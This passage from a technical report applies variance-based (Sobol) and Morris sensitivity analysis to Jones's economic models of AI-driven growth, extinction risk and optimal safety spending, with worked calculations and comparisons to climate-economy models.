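Those two numbers add up to 1.28. The excess over 1 is the interaction, which both totals include. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the general rule that total indices count an interaction among k inputs k times, so they sum to at least 1, while first-order indices leave interactions out and sum to at most 1. Both sums equal 1 only when the inputs do not interact. It would therefore be wrong to assign 72% of the variance to the hazard alone and only the remaining 28% to other inputs. Total indices are also harder to interpret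 when inputs are correlated. For the sum of two independent inputs with equal variance, each total index is 0.5, but if the inputs are perfectly correlated, both are zero, because fixing either input also fixes the other.

An input with a first-order index of zero can still matter a great deal. Suppose adopting AI is equally likely to make each generation better off by 1 unit or worse off by 1 unit, and the number of generations affected is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The total effect is +1, −1, +9 or −9. Learning the number of generations leaves the expected effect at zero, so its first-order index is zero. Its total index is 0.39 because, once we know whether the effect is a gain or a loss, the number of generations determines its size (own calculation).

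A milder version of this occurs in Jones's risk cutoffs at 10% growth, where a lower discount rate raises the cutoff when γ is 1.01 and lowers it when γ is 2. These opposite effects partly cancel when averaged over γ. If both values of γ are equally likely, and so are Jones's two discount rates (1% and −0.45%), the discount rate has an S of 0.04 and an ST of 0.11 (own calculation).

Only a total index of zero shows that an input has no effect anywhere in its range, as with the discount rate in the basic run-time model.

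### An exact example: what people would pay to remove the risk

Willingness to pay, the first term in Jones's approximation for the spending share, multiplies the mitigable share (φ), the risk without spending (p0) and the value of remaining life (V). If the number of years until the danger arrives is fixed, the adjustments for waiting and discounting only multiply the result by a constant. That constant scales every part of the variance equally and doesn't change each part's share of the total, so the output to decompose is Y = φ × p0 × V.

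Under Jones's uniform distributions (0 to 1 for φ, 0% to 2% for p0 and 90 to 270 for V), the mean of Y is 0.5 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.9 years of consumption. A ten-year wait would reduce this to about 0.6. The calculations below are this report's own and use those ranges.

The useful quantity for a product is each input's squared coefficient of variation (cv²), its variance divided by the square of its mean. A uniform distribution has a variance equal to its width squared over 12, so:

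- For φ, cv² = (1²/12) / 0.5² = 1/3.
- For p0, cv² = (0.02²/12) / 0.01² = 1/3.
- For V, cv² = (180²/12) / 180² = 1/12.

When inputs are independent, the mean of a squared product is the product of the mean squares, and each mean square is the squared mean times 1 + cv². The variance of Y is therefore

0.9² × [(4/3)(4/3)(13/12) − 1] = 0.81 × 25/27 = 0.75

The standard deviation is 0.87, almost as large as the mean.

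The pieces are just as easy to write down. Averaging over p0 and V gives φ's own piece, 1.8φ − 0.9. The piece for φ and p0 is 180 × (φ − 0.5) × (p0 − 0.01), and the piece for all three inputs is (φ − 0.5) × (p0 − 0.01) × (V − 180). As Owen and colleagues show for products in general, the variance of each piece is the squared mean of Y times the cv² of every input in it. The share of any piece is thus the product of its inputs' cv² divided by Π(1 + cv²) − 1, which here is 25/27:

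| Piece | Product of cv² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 1/3 | 0.36 |
| p0 | 1/3 | 0.36 |
| V | 1/12 | 0.09 |
| φ and p0 | 1/9 | 0.12 |
| φ and V | 1/36 | 0.03 |
| p0 and V | 1/36 | 0.03 |
| φ, p0 and V | 1/108 | 0.01 |

The shares add up to 1. The total index of φ is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.52, and p0 has the same total. The total index of V is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.16. The first-order indices sum to 0.81 and the total indices to 1.20.

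In one draw, with φ = 0.8, p0 = 1.5% and V = 240, willingness to pay is 2.88 years of consumption. The mean and the three single-input terms account for 2.19 of that, and the interactions account for the other 0.69. Without the interactions, the formula for willingness to pay is 1.8φ + 90p0 + 0.005V − 1.8, which captures 81% of the variance but is badly wrong for extreme inputs. If there is no risk (p0 = 0) and none of it could be removed (φ = 0), the formula gives −0.9 years of consumption for an average V instead of the correct value, zero.

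V ranks last because its range is narrow relative to its mean. Its highest value is three times its lowest, while the ranges of φ and p0 both start at zero. Any uniform distribution that starts at zero has a cv² of 1/3, whatever its upper limit. Jones's variation with p0 between 0% and 10% therefore multiplies the mean willingness to pay by five and its variance by 25 but leaves every index in the table unchanged.

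Letting the waiting time vary from 5 to 20 years, as Jones does, adds a fourth factor to the product. That factor's cv² is about 0.04 if the formula reconstructed earlier for the value of remaining life is right. The first-order indices then become roughly 0.33 for φ, 0.33 for p0, 0.08 for V and 0.04 for the waiting time.

### Which input to learn first, and which to fix

If a research funder could learn the true value of one input, and all inputs cost the same to study, the best choice for reducing the variance would be the input with the highest S. For willingness to pay, φ and p0 tie for the highest S, and V is a distant third. Analysts call this use of S factor prioritization.

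The index is an average over what the funder might find, and the result of a particular study could be quite different. Learning φ leaves a variance of 1.44φ². If φ is zero, no uncertainty is left, because there is nothing to pay for. If φ is 1, the remaining variance is 1.44, nearly twice the original 0.75. A φ above 0.72, which has a 28% probability under Jones's distribution, leaves willingness to pay more uncertain than before the study. Averaged over all values of φ, the remaining variance is 0.48, or 64% of the original, which matches an S of 0.36.

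The value of studying an input also depends on which inputs are already known. Learning p0 first removes 36% of the original variance on average. Learning it after φ removes 48%, and learning it last, after both φ and V, removes 52%. An input's S is the share removed when it is learned first, and its ST is the share removed when it is learned last. For a program that will study both φ and p0, the relevant measure is the group index, which is 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.84, compared with 0.48 for a program that studies φ and V.

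The other common use, factor fixing, simplifies a model by replacing an uncertain input with a constant. The analyst needs ST for this, since an input with a small S may still matter through interactions. Sobol' proved that the average squared error from fixing an input, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at least ST whatever constant the analyst chooses. If the analyst picks the constant at random from the input's range, this error is below three times ST more than half the time.

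The error from fixing an input can depend as much on the constant chosen as on the input's index. Fixing V at its mean of 180 gives an error of exactly 16% of the variance, the smallest possible. Fixing it at 90 or 270, the ends of its range, gives an error of 64%. There is no agreed threshold for a "near zero" index, but 0.16 is too high for most purposes, so V should probably stay in the analysis despite its low rank.

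Inputs that look negligible individually may not be negligible together. Sobol' tested his method on a product of eight inputs, two with a cv² of 1/3, like φ and p0, and six that varied much less. Each of the six has a first-order index of 0.02 and a total index of 0.04. As a group, their total index is 0.23 (own calculation). An analyst who checked them individually and then fixed all six would lose almost a quarter of the variance, so the group's own total index is the one to check before fixing the group.

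### Why growth-risk models interact so much

When inputs are multiplied, the effect of changing one is proportional to the product of the others. An extra percentage point of extinction risk adds 1.8 years of consumption to willingness to pay if φ is 1 and V is 180, but adds nothing if φ is zero. A sum of separate effects cannot reproduce this dependence, so multiplying inputs that vary always creates an interaction.

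The size of the interaction depends on how uncertain the inputs are relative to their means. If φ, p0 and V each had a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, interactions would account for about 1% of the variance, compared with 19% under Jones's ranges (own calculation). This helps explain why many large models are close to additive. Owen and colleagues cite a financial valuation problem with 360 inputs whose output is very nearly a sum of separate effects. Francom and Nachtsheim analyzed a ten-input model of material strength in which one input alone explained about 70% of the variance and the largest interaction explained 6%.

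Growth-risk models multiply many inputs that could plausibly be close to zero or several times the best guess. They multiply the value of the future by the probability of survival, because the future has value only if people survive to enjoy it. A more valuable future therefore increases the expected loss from a given extinction risk, and a higher risk reduces the expected value of future gains.

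The spending model is also multiplicative. Before choosing specific functions, Jones derives a general condition for the best spending share (s), in which s/(1 − s) equals the product of three factors: the percentage fall in extinction risk from a 1% increase in spending, the risk itself, and the value of future life relative to current consumption. His rough lower bounds for these factors are 0.01, 1% and 180, which multiply to 1.8%. A tenfold error in any factor changes the product tenfold, but the change in percentage points depends on the other two.

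Interactions can matter more in models of the risk alone, because these often multiply a chain of probabilities. The interactive model described earlier has six. If each were independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which is simpler than the distributions that model uses, every probability would have a first-order index of 0.07 and a total index of 0.30 (own calculation). The six first-order indices would sum to 0.43, leaving 57% of the variance to interactions. Learning the value of any one probability would therefore reduce the variance of the risk estimate by only 7% on average, even though each probability is involved in 30% of it.

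Interactions can also come from sources other than multiplication. In the run-time table, curvature makes no difference at a hazard of 2% because the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The spending model has a similar floor at zero, and the effect of safety effectiveness (ξ) in that model can't be written as a simple product. The indices for willingness to pay therefore can't be used for the spending share, whose indices have no comparable closed formula and require simulation.

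## Why changing one input at a time misleads in these models

In Jones's spending paper, the best spending share never falls below 5% of GDP when one input changes at a time, but it is zero in a third of the draws when all five inputs vary together.

### Single low inputs and combinations

Jones moves each input down and then up from a baseline at which the best share of GDP to spend on safety is 15.8%. The table below shows those results next to the value of the first dollar of safety spending divided by its cost, aφp0W in the spending model (own calculation). This ratio is 4.2 at baseline, and the best share is zero whenever the ratio is 1 or less.

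| Input | Low value | Best share | Ratio | High value | Best share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (p0) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2.1 | 2% | 23.2% | 8.5 |
| Mitigable share (φ) | 0.2 | 5.9% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 20.8% | 6.8 |
| Safety effectiveness (ξ) | 0.2 | 7.2% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 9.8 |
| Value of remaining life (V), in years of consumption | 90 | 8.3% | 2.1 | 270 | 20.2% | 6.3 |
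| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 5 | 16.9% | 2.6 | 20 | 10.2% | 5.1 |

No single change brings the ratio down to 1, but several come close, and two of them together are usually enough. Five of the six possible pairs of low values for p0, φ, ξ and V make the best share zero. The sixth, which halves both the risk and the value of life, leaves it at 0.6% of GDP (own calculation).

The bars also stop well short of the ranges in the simulation, where p0, φ and ξ can all fall to zero. A low enough value of any one of them can reduce spending to zero on its own. Jones points out that cutting φ or ξ to a fifth of its baseline would have this effect, as would a risk of 0.1%. With everything else at baseline, the exact thresholds are 0.12 for φ, 0.15 for ξ and 0.24% for p0. Values below these thresholds make up 12%, 15% and 12% of the inputs' respective ranges (own calculation). No value of V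 or T within Jones's ranges has the same effect.

In about four-fifths of the zero-spending draws, at least one of φ, ξ and p0 is below its threshold. In the other fifth, none of them is, and spending is zero only because several inputs are moderately unfavorable at once (own calculation). Jones's explanation of low risk combined with ineffective mitigation describes the general pattern, but very low risk or very ineffective mitigation can be enough on its own. In some other draws, an input is below its threshold but spending is still worthwhile because the other inputs are favorable.

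The bars are a poor guide to which input most threatens the case for spending. Lowering φ to 0.2 reduces the best share to 5.9%, and lowering ξ to 0.2 reduces it only to 7.2%. Yet the lower ξ leaves the ratio closer to 1, so a smaller further setback would end spending. ξ looks like the least important of the five inputs when measured by the gap between its low and high bars, which is 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for p0 and for φ. The gap is small partly because spending rises and then falls as ξ increases, so both of its bars are below the baseline.

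### The effect of an input depends on the starting point

In the run-time model, single changes can mislead with only two inputs. In the earlier decomposition of Jones's four run times, the hazard accounted for 44% of the variance and curvature for 28%. A one-at-a-time analysis of the same four numbers gives a different answer for each baseline (own calculation, in years):

| Baseline | Run time | Change γ only | Change h only | Sum of the two | Change both |
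|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, h = 1% | 40 | −35.5 | −40 | −75.5 | −40 |
| γ = 1, h = 2% | 0 | 0 | +40 | +40 | +4.5 |
| γ = 2, h = 1% | 4.5 | +35.5 | −4.5 | +31 | −4.5 |
| γ = 2, h = 2% | 0 | 0 | +4.5 | +4.5 | +40 |

The last row is the most misleading. From the cautious values of both inputs, changing curvature alone has no effect and changing the hazard alone adds 4.5 years, but changing both adds 40 years, almost nine times the sum of the separate effects. An analyst who changed one input at a time could wrongly conclude that it is safe to fix γ at 2 and study only the hazard.

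An analyst who starts from γ = 1 and a 1% hazard has the opposite problem. Both effects look very large, and together they would remove 75.5 years from a run time of 40. Jones's two headline comparisons start from this cell. One doubles the hazard under logarithmic utility, and the other raises γ from 1 to 2 while keeping the hazard at 1%. Both comparisons are correct, but they show each input where it has the most influence.

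The ranking also changes with the baseline. The hazard has the larger effect from three of the baselines, and curvature has the larger effect from the fourth. A Sobol analysis averages over all four, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one.

Local analysis does even worse at a cautious baseline. With a 2% hazard, 10% growth and a life-year worth 6 years of consumption, the best run time is zero, and it stays at zero after any small change. Every input therefore has a slope of zero, which would suggest that none of them matters. Yet running the AI becomes optimal if, with the other inputs fixed, the hazard falls below 1.67%, growth rises above 12%, or a life-year is worth less than 5 years of consumption (own calculation). Changing curvature alone never makes running it optimal.

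### Lower discounting can raise or lower the risk cutoff

In the cutoff model, the starting point can change an effect's direction as well as its size. For a singularity with γ = 2, Jones's cutoffs at two discount rates (r) and two mortality rates are:

| | Mortality stays at 1% | Mortality falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| r = −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Jones's baseline is the top left cell. From there, lower discounting alone reduces the cutoff by 4 percentage points and halving mortality alone raises it by 23.3. Adding these effects gives a cutoff of 26.4%, but the cutoff with both changes is 91.2%. When mortality is halved, lower discounting raises the cutoff by almost 61 points, and its average effect over the two columns is an increase of 28 points. A one-at-a-time analysis from the baseline would therefore understate the effect of discounting and get its direction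 wrong.

With equal weight on the four cells, mortality accounts for 63% of the variance, discounting for 16% and their interaction for 21% (own calculation). The total index for discounting, which includes the interaction, is therefore 37%, more than twice its first-order index of 16%.

The reversal comes from r + m, the combined rate of discounting and mortality. Halving mortality makes a future at the maximum possible utility worth a third more when r is 1%, and eleven times as much when r is −0.45%. If AI doesn't affect mortality, lower discounting mainly increases the value that extinction would destroy.

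A very small reduction in mortality is enough to cancel the negative effect. If AI reduced mortality from 1% to 0.97%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to about 103, the cutoff would be 8.6% at both discount rates (own calculation). With any larger reduction, lower discounting raises the cutoff. The baseline result therefore holds only if AI barely reduces mortality. Jones considers that unlikely, because he argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10% would surely also produce innovations that reduce mortality.

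The 91.2% deserves less confidence than the reversal. Jones chose −0.45% for r because welfare is still finite at that value, but barely. With r at zero, the cutoffs would be 4.8% without the mortality gain and 52% with it (own calculation). Discounting would still have opposite effects in the two columns, but the highest cutoff would be much lower.

The effect of the utility function's curvature, γ, also depends on the other inputs. At Jones's baseline, raising γ from 1.01 to 3 lowers the singularity cutoff from 93.4% to 2.6%. With lower discounting and halved mortality, the same change lowers it only from 99.2% to 91.0%. An analyst who varied only γ from the second starting point would conclude that curvature, the input Jones emphasizes most, makes little difference.

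### Single changes reach little of the input space

These examples involve two inputs at a time. Saltelli and Annoni gave a general argument for models with many inputs in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), which Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues set out step by step in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019). If every input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a square for two inputs, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. With the baseline at the center, moving one input as far as it will go leads to the middle of a face, half a unit away, and never to a corner.

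All of these points lie on the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With n inputs, the ball takes up a share of the cube equal to

π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ × Γ(n/2 + 1))

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. For the five inputs of Jones's spending model, it is 16% (own calculation). Even these figures are generous, because the runs do not fill the ball. They lie on a few straight lines through its center, a shape that Saltelli and colleagues call a "hypercross". Meanwhile the corners multiply and move further away. Five inputs have 32 corners, each more than twice as far from the baseline as any single change can reach.

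This argument shows where the runs are, but it doesn't measure how wrong the conclusions will be. If the inputs' effects simply add up, an analyst can predict every corner exactly from single changes, however many inputs there are. Otherwise, single changes can fail even where the ball covers most of the space, as they do in the two-input run-time grid. Adding inputs makes this problem worse because it leaves more combinations unchecked.

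Changing two inputs at a time, as Jones's tables do, only partly solves the problem. Suppose growth in the run-time model can also be 10% or 20%. At the starting point of γ = 2, a 2% hazard and 10% growth, the best run time is zero. Changing each input alone and adding up the effects gives 6.8 years, but changing all three together gives 70 years. A prediction based on every single change and every pair of changes is 59 years, still 11 years too low (own calculation). The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five inputs to 45 for ten.

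### How common the practice is

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas, published between 2012 and 2017. They found that 34% used one-at-a-time methods, 41% used global methods, and the rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Changing one input at a time is adequate when a model is linear, but only 7% of the models were demonstrably linear, and 61% were clearly nonlinear.

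*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), an article by Saltelli, reports a much worse result from an earlier count: about 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 did not vary the inputs together. That count came from searching papers for the names of known global methods. Saltelli and colleagues explain that such a search misses simple global methods, such as plotting a simulation's output against each input, and includes papers that use "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. The review of 280 papers is probably the better guide to leading work, though it covers only heavily cited papers.

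More recent reviews of single fields suggest that changing one input at a time is still common. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, examined 131 papers on real options, the branch of investment analysis that values the option to delay, expand or abandon a project. Deciding when to run a risky AI and when to stop is a similar problem. One-at-a-time analysis appeared in 66% of the papers, two-at-a-time analysis in 22%, and a global method in only four papers. The sample included only papers that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so practice in the whole field may be weaker still. In research on lithium-ion batteries, Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025), in *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, describe one-at-a-time methods as arguably the most common choice, even though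 the standard battery model is highly nonlinear.

Jones's combination of bars and random draws is typical of economics. Saltelli and colleagues noticed that papers in economics and finance often pair a global uncertainty analysis with a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. They trace part of the confusion to the economist Edward Leamer's 1985 paper "Sensitivity analysis would help", which was about whether a statistical result survives different modeling choices. Many economists still use "sensitivity analysis" in that sense. The random draws are the right tool for Jones's question, which is whether large spending is justified under a wide range of assumptions. An analyst could also use them to learn which inputs matter, by plotting the spending share against each input in turn.

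Saltelli and colleagues suggest that modelers may also avoid global methods deliberately, because an honest treatment of uncertainty can produce a wider range of answers than they want. This doesn't apply to Jones, who published the full distribution, including the one-third of draws that were zero.

### A changed ranking in a climate-economy model

DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of climate change and the world economy, is the closest well-studied relative of the growth-risk models. Nordhaus changed inputs one at a time to choose eight influential ones, which he then studied in more detail. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, found that the ranking of the eight depended on how far they moved each one. For the social cost of carbon (the damage done by an extra unit of emissions), climate sensitivity mattered more than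 productivity growth after a move of one standard deviation, less after two, and more again after three. When they varied the eight inputs together, using Nordhaus's own distributions, the same three inputs still ranked highest for the social cost of carbon. But interactions between pairs accounted for 42% of its variance, and for 61% of the variance of emissions in 2105. The ranking changed more when they let all of the model's inputs vary by 10% in either direction. The two most influential inputs for the social cost of carbon were then the exponent on capital in the production function and the exponent in the damage function, neither among Nordhaus's eight. One of the eight, the total stock of fossil fuels, ranked no higher than 26th for any of four policy outputs.

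The new ranking reflects the new ranges as well as the new method. Anderson and colleagues used a uniform range of 10% either way for well-measured and speculative inputs alike, whereas Nordhaus based his distributions on expert opinion. They got consistent results with 5% and 20%, but those ranges also ignore how uncertain each input is. Their analysis is strong evidence against choosing inputs in advance and weaker evidence about which inputs deserve the most research. When they took the well-being of all generations as the output, the curvature of utility was the dominant input.

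Other work on climate-economy models also finds strong interactions. In *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* (2014), Butler, Reed and colleagues applied Sobol's method to three policy scenarios in DICE. The paper's highlights report that significant interactions change over time and differ between policies, and that expert-based assessments had misclassified some sensitivities. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) finds that, for emissions, the total indices of the temperature sensitivity and climate damage inputs are much larger than their first-order indices.

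### Where one-at-a-time analysis works

One-at-a-time analysis is easy to interpret and needs few model runs. If only one input moves, any change in the output must come from that input, and a reader can check the result without knowing any statistics. Jones's ten changes to the five inputs need only eleven runs, including the baseline. When each run takes hours, the number of runs can determine which analyses are feasible, though it hardly matters for a model that solves instantly.

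Changing one input at a time is also less likely to make a model fail. In the cutoff model, drawing discounting and mortality at random can produce infinite welfare, while small steps from a sensible baseline do not. Saltelli and colleagues argue that such failures are useful because they expose errors that a modeler would otherwise miss.

Changing one input at a time gives exact results when the inputs' effects add up. Under logarithmic utility, the best run time is 1/h − v/g, so the effects of the hazard h and the value of a life-year v add up as long as the answer is positive. Starting from Jones's 40 years, reducing v from 6 to 5 adds 10 years, and reducing h from 1% to 0.8% adds 25. Making both changes adds exactly 35 (own calculation).

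Changing one input at a time also answers some questions directly. If a government accepts all of Jones's baseline values except the value of life, which it sets at $5 million instead of $10 million, its best spending share is 8.3% of GDP. Variance shares don't provide that figure. The 2017 preprint of *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* notes that modelers often feel comfortable with their baseline and don't want to move far from it. Staying close to the baseline is reasonable when data support it, as they do to some extent for the value of life but not for the hazard or the effectiveness of safety spending.

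A quick way to test whether single changes are adequate for a pair of inputs is to change both together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. In the spending model, raising p0 to 2% and φ to 0.8 would give a share of 28.2% if the separate effects added up. The actual share is 28.1%, so the bars are a good guide for that pair. Raising p0 to 2% while lowering ξ to 0.2 would give 14.6%, but the actual share is 22.3% (own calculation). The gap arises because lowering ξ, which makes safety work less effective, cuts spending by 8.6 percentage points at Jones's baseline risk of 1% but by less than one point when the risk is 2%.

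## Screening with the Morris method and estimating Sobol indices by simulation

The Morris method changes one input at a time from many starting points, so it does not rely on a single baseline. It needs far fewer model runs than estimating Sobol indices does, but it only ranks the inputs and does not give shares of the variance.

### Running the Morris method

The analyst rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and restricts it to a few equally spaced levels, often four (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). Starting from a random point on this grid, the analyst moves one input by a fixed step, leaves it there, then does the same with each other input in turn. This path is called a trajectory. With an even number of levels L, the usual step is L/(2(L − 1)), or two-thirds of the range for four levels. Each move produces one elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the step, and the step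 is negative if the input moved down.

With Jones's ranges for the spending model, the four levels of the risk without spending (p0) are 0%, 0.67%, 1.33% and 2%, and the four levels of the time until the danger arrives (T) are 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. One possible trajectory is below (own calculation). Effects are in percentage points of GDP per full range of the input.

| Run | Move | Best share of GDP | Elementary effect |
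|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start: p0 = 0.67%, φ = 1, ξ = 0.33, V = 150, T = 20 | 11.70% | |
| 2 | Value of remaining life (V) from 150 to 270 | 17.38% | +8.5 |
| 3 | Safety effectiveness (ξ) from 0.33 to 0.99 | 4.48% | −19.4 |
| 4 | Risk (p0) from 0.67% to 2% | 5.64% | +1.7 |
| 5 | Years until the danger (T) from 20 to 10 | 10.65% | −7.5 |
| 6 | Mitigable share (φ) from 1 to 0.33 | 8.37% | +3.4 |

In Jones's bars, ξ appeared to be the least important input and p0 one of the two most important. On this trajectory, ξ has the largest effect and p0 the smallest. By the time p0 changes, safety work is so effective that even tripling the risk requires only a slightly larger budget. One trajectory is no better evidence than one baseline, so the analyst repeats the procedure from other random starting points.

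Each run in the middle of a trajectory ends one move and starts the next. A model with k inputs therefore needs k + 1 runs per trajectory, and r trajectories take r(k + 1) runs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a simulator of human physiology, used 20 trajectories on seven inputs, which took 160 runs per scenario. Twenty trajectories through Jones's five inputs would take 120 runs.

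The Morris method saves many more runs when the model is large. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) applied it to an energy model with about 350 uncertain inputs. Twenty trajectories through 350 inputs take about 7,000 runs, while the Sobol design described below would take 1.4 million with 4,096 rows (own calculation). The same study warns that Morris rankings can depend on the units of the inputs. In the trajectory above, a one-year change in T changes the best share by half a percentage point, and a one-percentage-point change in the risk p0 changes it by 0.9 points. These effects are not comparable because the inputs have different units. Measuring every step as a fraction of the input's range removes the dependence on units, but it makes the ranking depend on the width of the range.

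### Why the mean effect can mislead

Morris summarized each input's elementary effects by their mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ. Francom and Nachtsheim distinguish three cases. If every effect is zero, the input is negligible. If the effects are equal and nonzero, the input has a linear effect and does not interact with other inputs. If they vary, the input has a nonlinear effect, interacts with other inputs, or both, and the method does not show which.

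The mean can understate an input's influence when the input raises the output in some places and lowers it in others. The table below shows how the best spending share changes when ξ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and when T rises from 5 to 20 years, at three levels of risk. The other inputs stay at Jones's baseline. Jones published the results for a 1% risk, and the rest were calculated for this report.

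| Risk without spending | ξ from 0.2 to 0.8 | Change | T from 5 to 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% to 8.8% | +8.8 | 4.7% to 5.9% | +1.2 |
| 1% | 7.2% to 12.5% | +5.3 | 16.9% to 10.2% | −6.7 |
| 2% | 22.3% to 16.3% | −6.0 | 28.3% to 14.5% | −13.8 |

At a 0.5% risk, spending on safety work with an effectiveness of 0.2 is not worthwhile, but raising the effectiveness to 0.8 makes it so. At a 2% risk and an effectiveness of 0.2, society spends 22.3% of GDP and removes only 39% of the mitigable risk. Raising the effectiveness to 0.8 lowers spending to 16.3% of GDP, because that amount removes 93% of the mitigable risk and leaves little for further spending to remove.

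The three changes for ξ average 2.7 percentage points, because the fall at high risk cancels much of the two rises. Their mean absolute value is 6.7 points, and their standard deviation is 7.7. In 2007 Francesca Campolongo and colleagues proposed ranking inputs by the mean absolute value, written μ*, so that effects of opposite sign don't cancel.

The timing of the danger (T) matters more than the effectiveness of safety work (ξ) when the two are ranked by the size of μ, but less when they are ranked by μ*. The move in ξ covers 61% of its range, and the move in T covers all of it. Scaled to the full range, μ is 4.5 and μ* is 11.1 for ξ, compared with −6.4 and 7.2 for T (own calculation).

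Morris intended analysts to read μ and σ together, and anyone who did so would notice that σ for ξ is nearly three times μ. The mean size of the effects is harder to misread than μ, but it hides their direction, so both are worth reporting.

All the spread in the ξ column comes from interaction with p0, because ξ starts at the same value and changes by the same amount each time. In a full Morris analysis, the starting value of ξ would also vary, so some of the spread would come from curvature in ξ.

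The same six solutions for ξ also show how Morris's summaries relate to Sobol indices. If the three risks are equally likely, and so are the two values of ξ, the variance of the best share is 49.7. The variance from ξ alone is the square of half the mean change, (2.7/2)² = 1.8, so ξ has a first-order index (S) of 0.04. Its total index (ST) uses a quarter of the mean squared change, 47.2/4 = 11.8, which gives 0.24 (own calculation). An input with a small μ therefore has a small S, but it can still have a large μ* and a large ST.

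### Gaps in the grid

Jones's ranges for p0, φ and ξ all start at zero, so a four-level grid sets each of them to zero at a quarter of its points. As a result, the best spending share is zero at 59% of the 1,024 grid points, compared with 33% of Jones's random draws (own calculation). Changing V or T has no effect when p0, φ or ξ is zero, which is the case for 58% of the possible moves in V or T. A standard Morris grid would therefore understate the importance of V and T in this model.

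One remedy is to put the levels inside the range, at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, describe a design that spaces its levels this way. They also point out that random trajectories can leave large gaps and repeat the same points. Campolongo and colleagues dealt with this by generating many trajectories and keeping those farthest apart, but that tends to push the points toward the edges of the input space, where most of the spending model's artificial zeros are. Yu and Joseph's own design spreads the points more evenly, including through the interior.

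Some models also fail at certain grid points, as the cutoff model does when welfare is infinite. *An Open Reliability Atlas* calculates an elementary effect only if both of the runs it compares passed the simulator's checks. That is sensible when failures are rare, but if they cluster in one part of the input space, the remaining effects describe only the rest of it.

The sample of effects is usually small, so the ranking is approximate. If the effects of ξ had a standard deviation of 12.8 per full range, as the three above do, 20 trajectories would estimate their mean with a standard error of about 3 points (own calculation). Still, a few trajectories can be enough to find a dominant input. Francom and Nachtsheim ran their ten-input model of material strength only 44 times (four trajectories) and identified the three inputs with the highest Sobol indices.

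### Estimating Sobol indices from two samples

Estimating an input's first-order index directly would take two nested loops. The analyst would fix the input at one value, run the model many times to find the average output, and repeat this for many values of the input. The standard method replaces the nested loops with pairs of runs that share some of their inputs:

1. Draw N rows of 2k numbers between 0 and 1. The first k columns form a matrix A and the other k columns form a matrix B. Convert each number to its input's range, so that 0.75 becomes a risk of 1.5% if p0 runs from 0% to 2%.
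2. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with the same column from B. Call this hybrid matrix A_B⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Solve the model for every row of A, B and the k hybrid matrices.
4. Estimate the output's variance from the results for A and B, then calculate the indices from matching rows.

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, recommend a formula from Saltelli and colleagues for the first-order index and one from the statistician Michiel Jansen for the total index:

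S ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(B) × [f(A_B⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(A)] / Var(Y)

ST ≈ (1/2N) × Σ [f(A) − f(A_B⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / Var(Y)

Here f is the model's output for a row, and the sums run over all N rows. Jansen also has a formula for the first-order index:

S ≈ 1 − (1/2N) × Σ [f(B) − f(A_B⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / Var(Y)

Jansen's formulas follow from the fact that half the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution equals the variance on average. Corresponding rows of A and A_B⁽ⁱ⁾ differ only in input i, so half the squared difference between their model outputs measures the variance that remains when every other input is known. Corresponding rows of B and A_B⁽ⁱ⁾ share only input i, so the same calculation measures the variance that remains when only that input is known. Saltelli's formula also uses B and A_B⁽ⁱ⁾ but calculates the covariance of their outputs, since two runs that share only input i can be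 correlated only through it.

In one example row for the spending model, A has a risk p0 of 0.5% and a ξ of 0.8, B has a risk of 2% and a ξ of 0.2, and the other inputs are at baseline in both. The best share is 8.8% for A and 22.3% for B. Replacing A's risk with B's gives 16.3%, and replacing A's ξ with B's gives 0%. This row contributes ½ × (8.8 − 16.3)² = 28 to the sum for the total index of p0, and ½ × (8.8 − 0)² = 39 to the sum for ξ. In Saltelli's first-order formula, it contributes 22.3 × (16.3 − 8.8) = +167 for p0 and 22.3 × (0 − 8.8) = −196 for ξ.

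A single row gives little information, but the averages are correct. Over all 36 possible pairs of rows from the six-solution example, the total-index contributions for ξ average 11.8 and the first-order products average 1.8, which match the earlier figures (own calculation).

The design needs N(k + 2) model runs, with N runs for A, N for B and N for each of the k hybrids. For Jones's five inputs and N = 4,096, that is 4,096 × 7 = 28,672 runs. Jones's 10 million draws would be enough for almost 350 such analyses.

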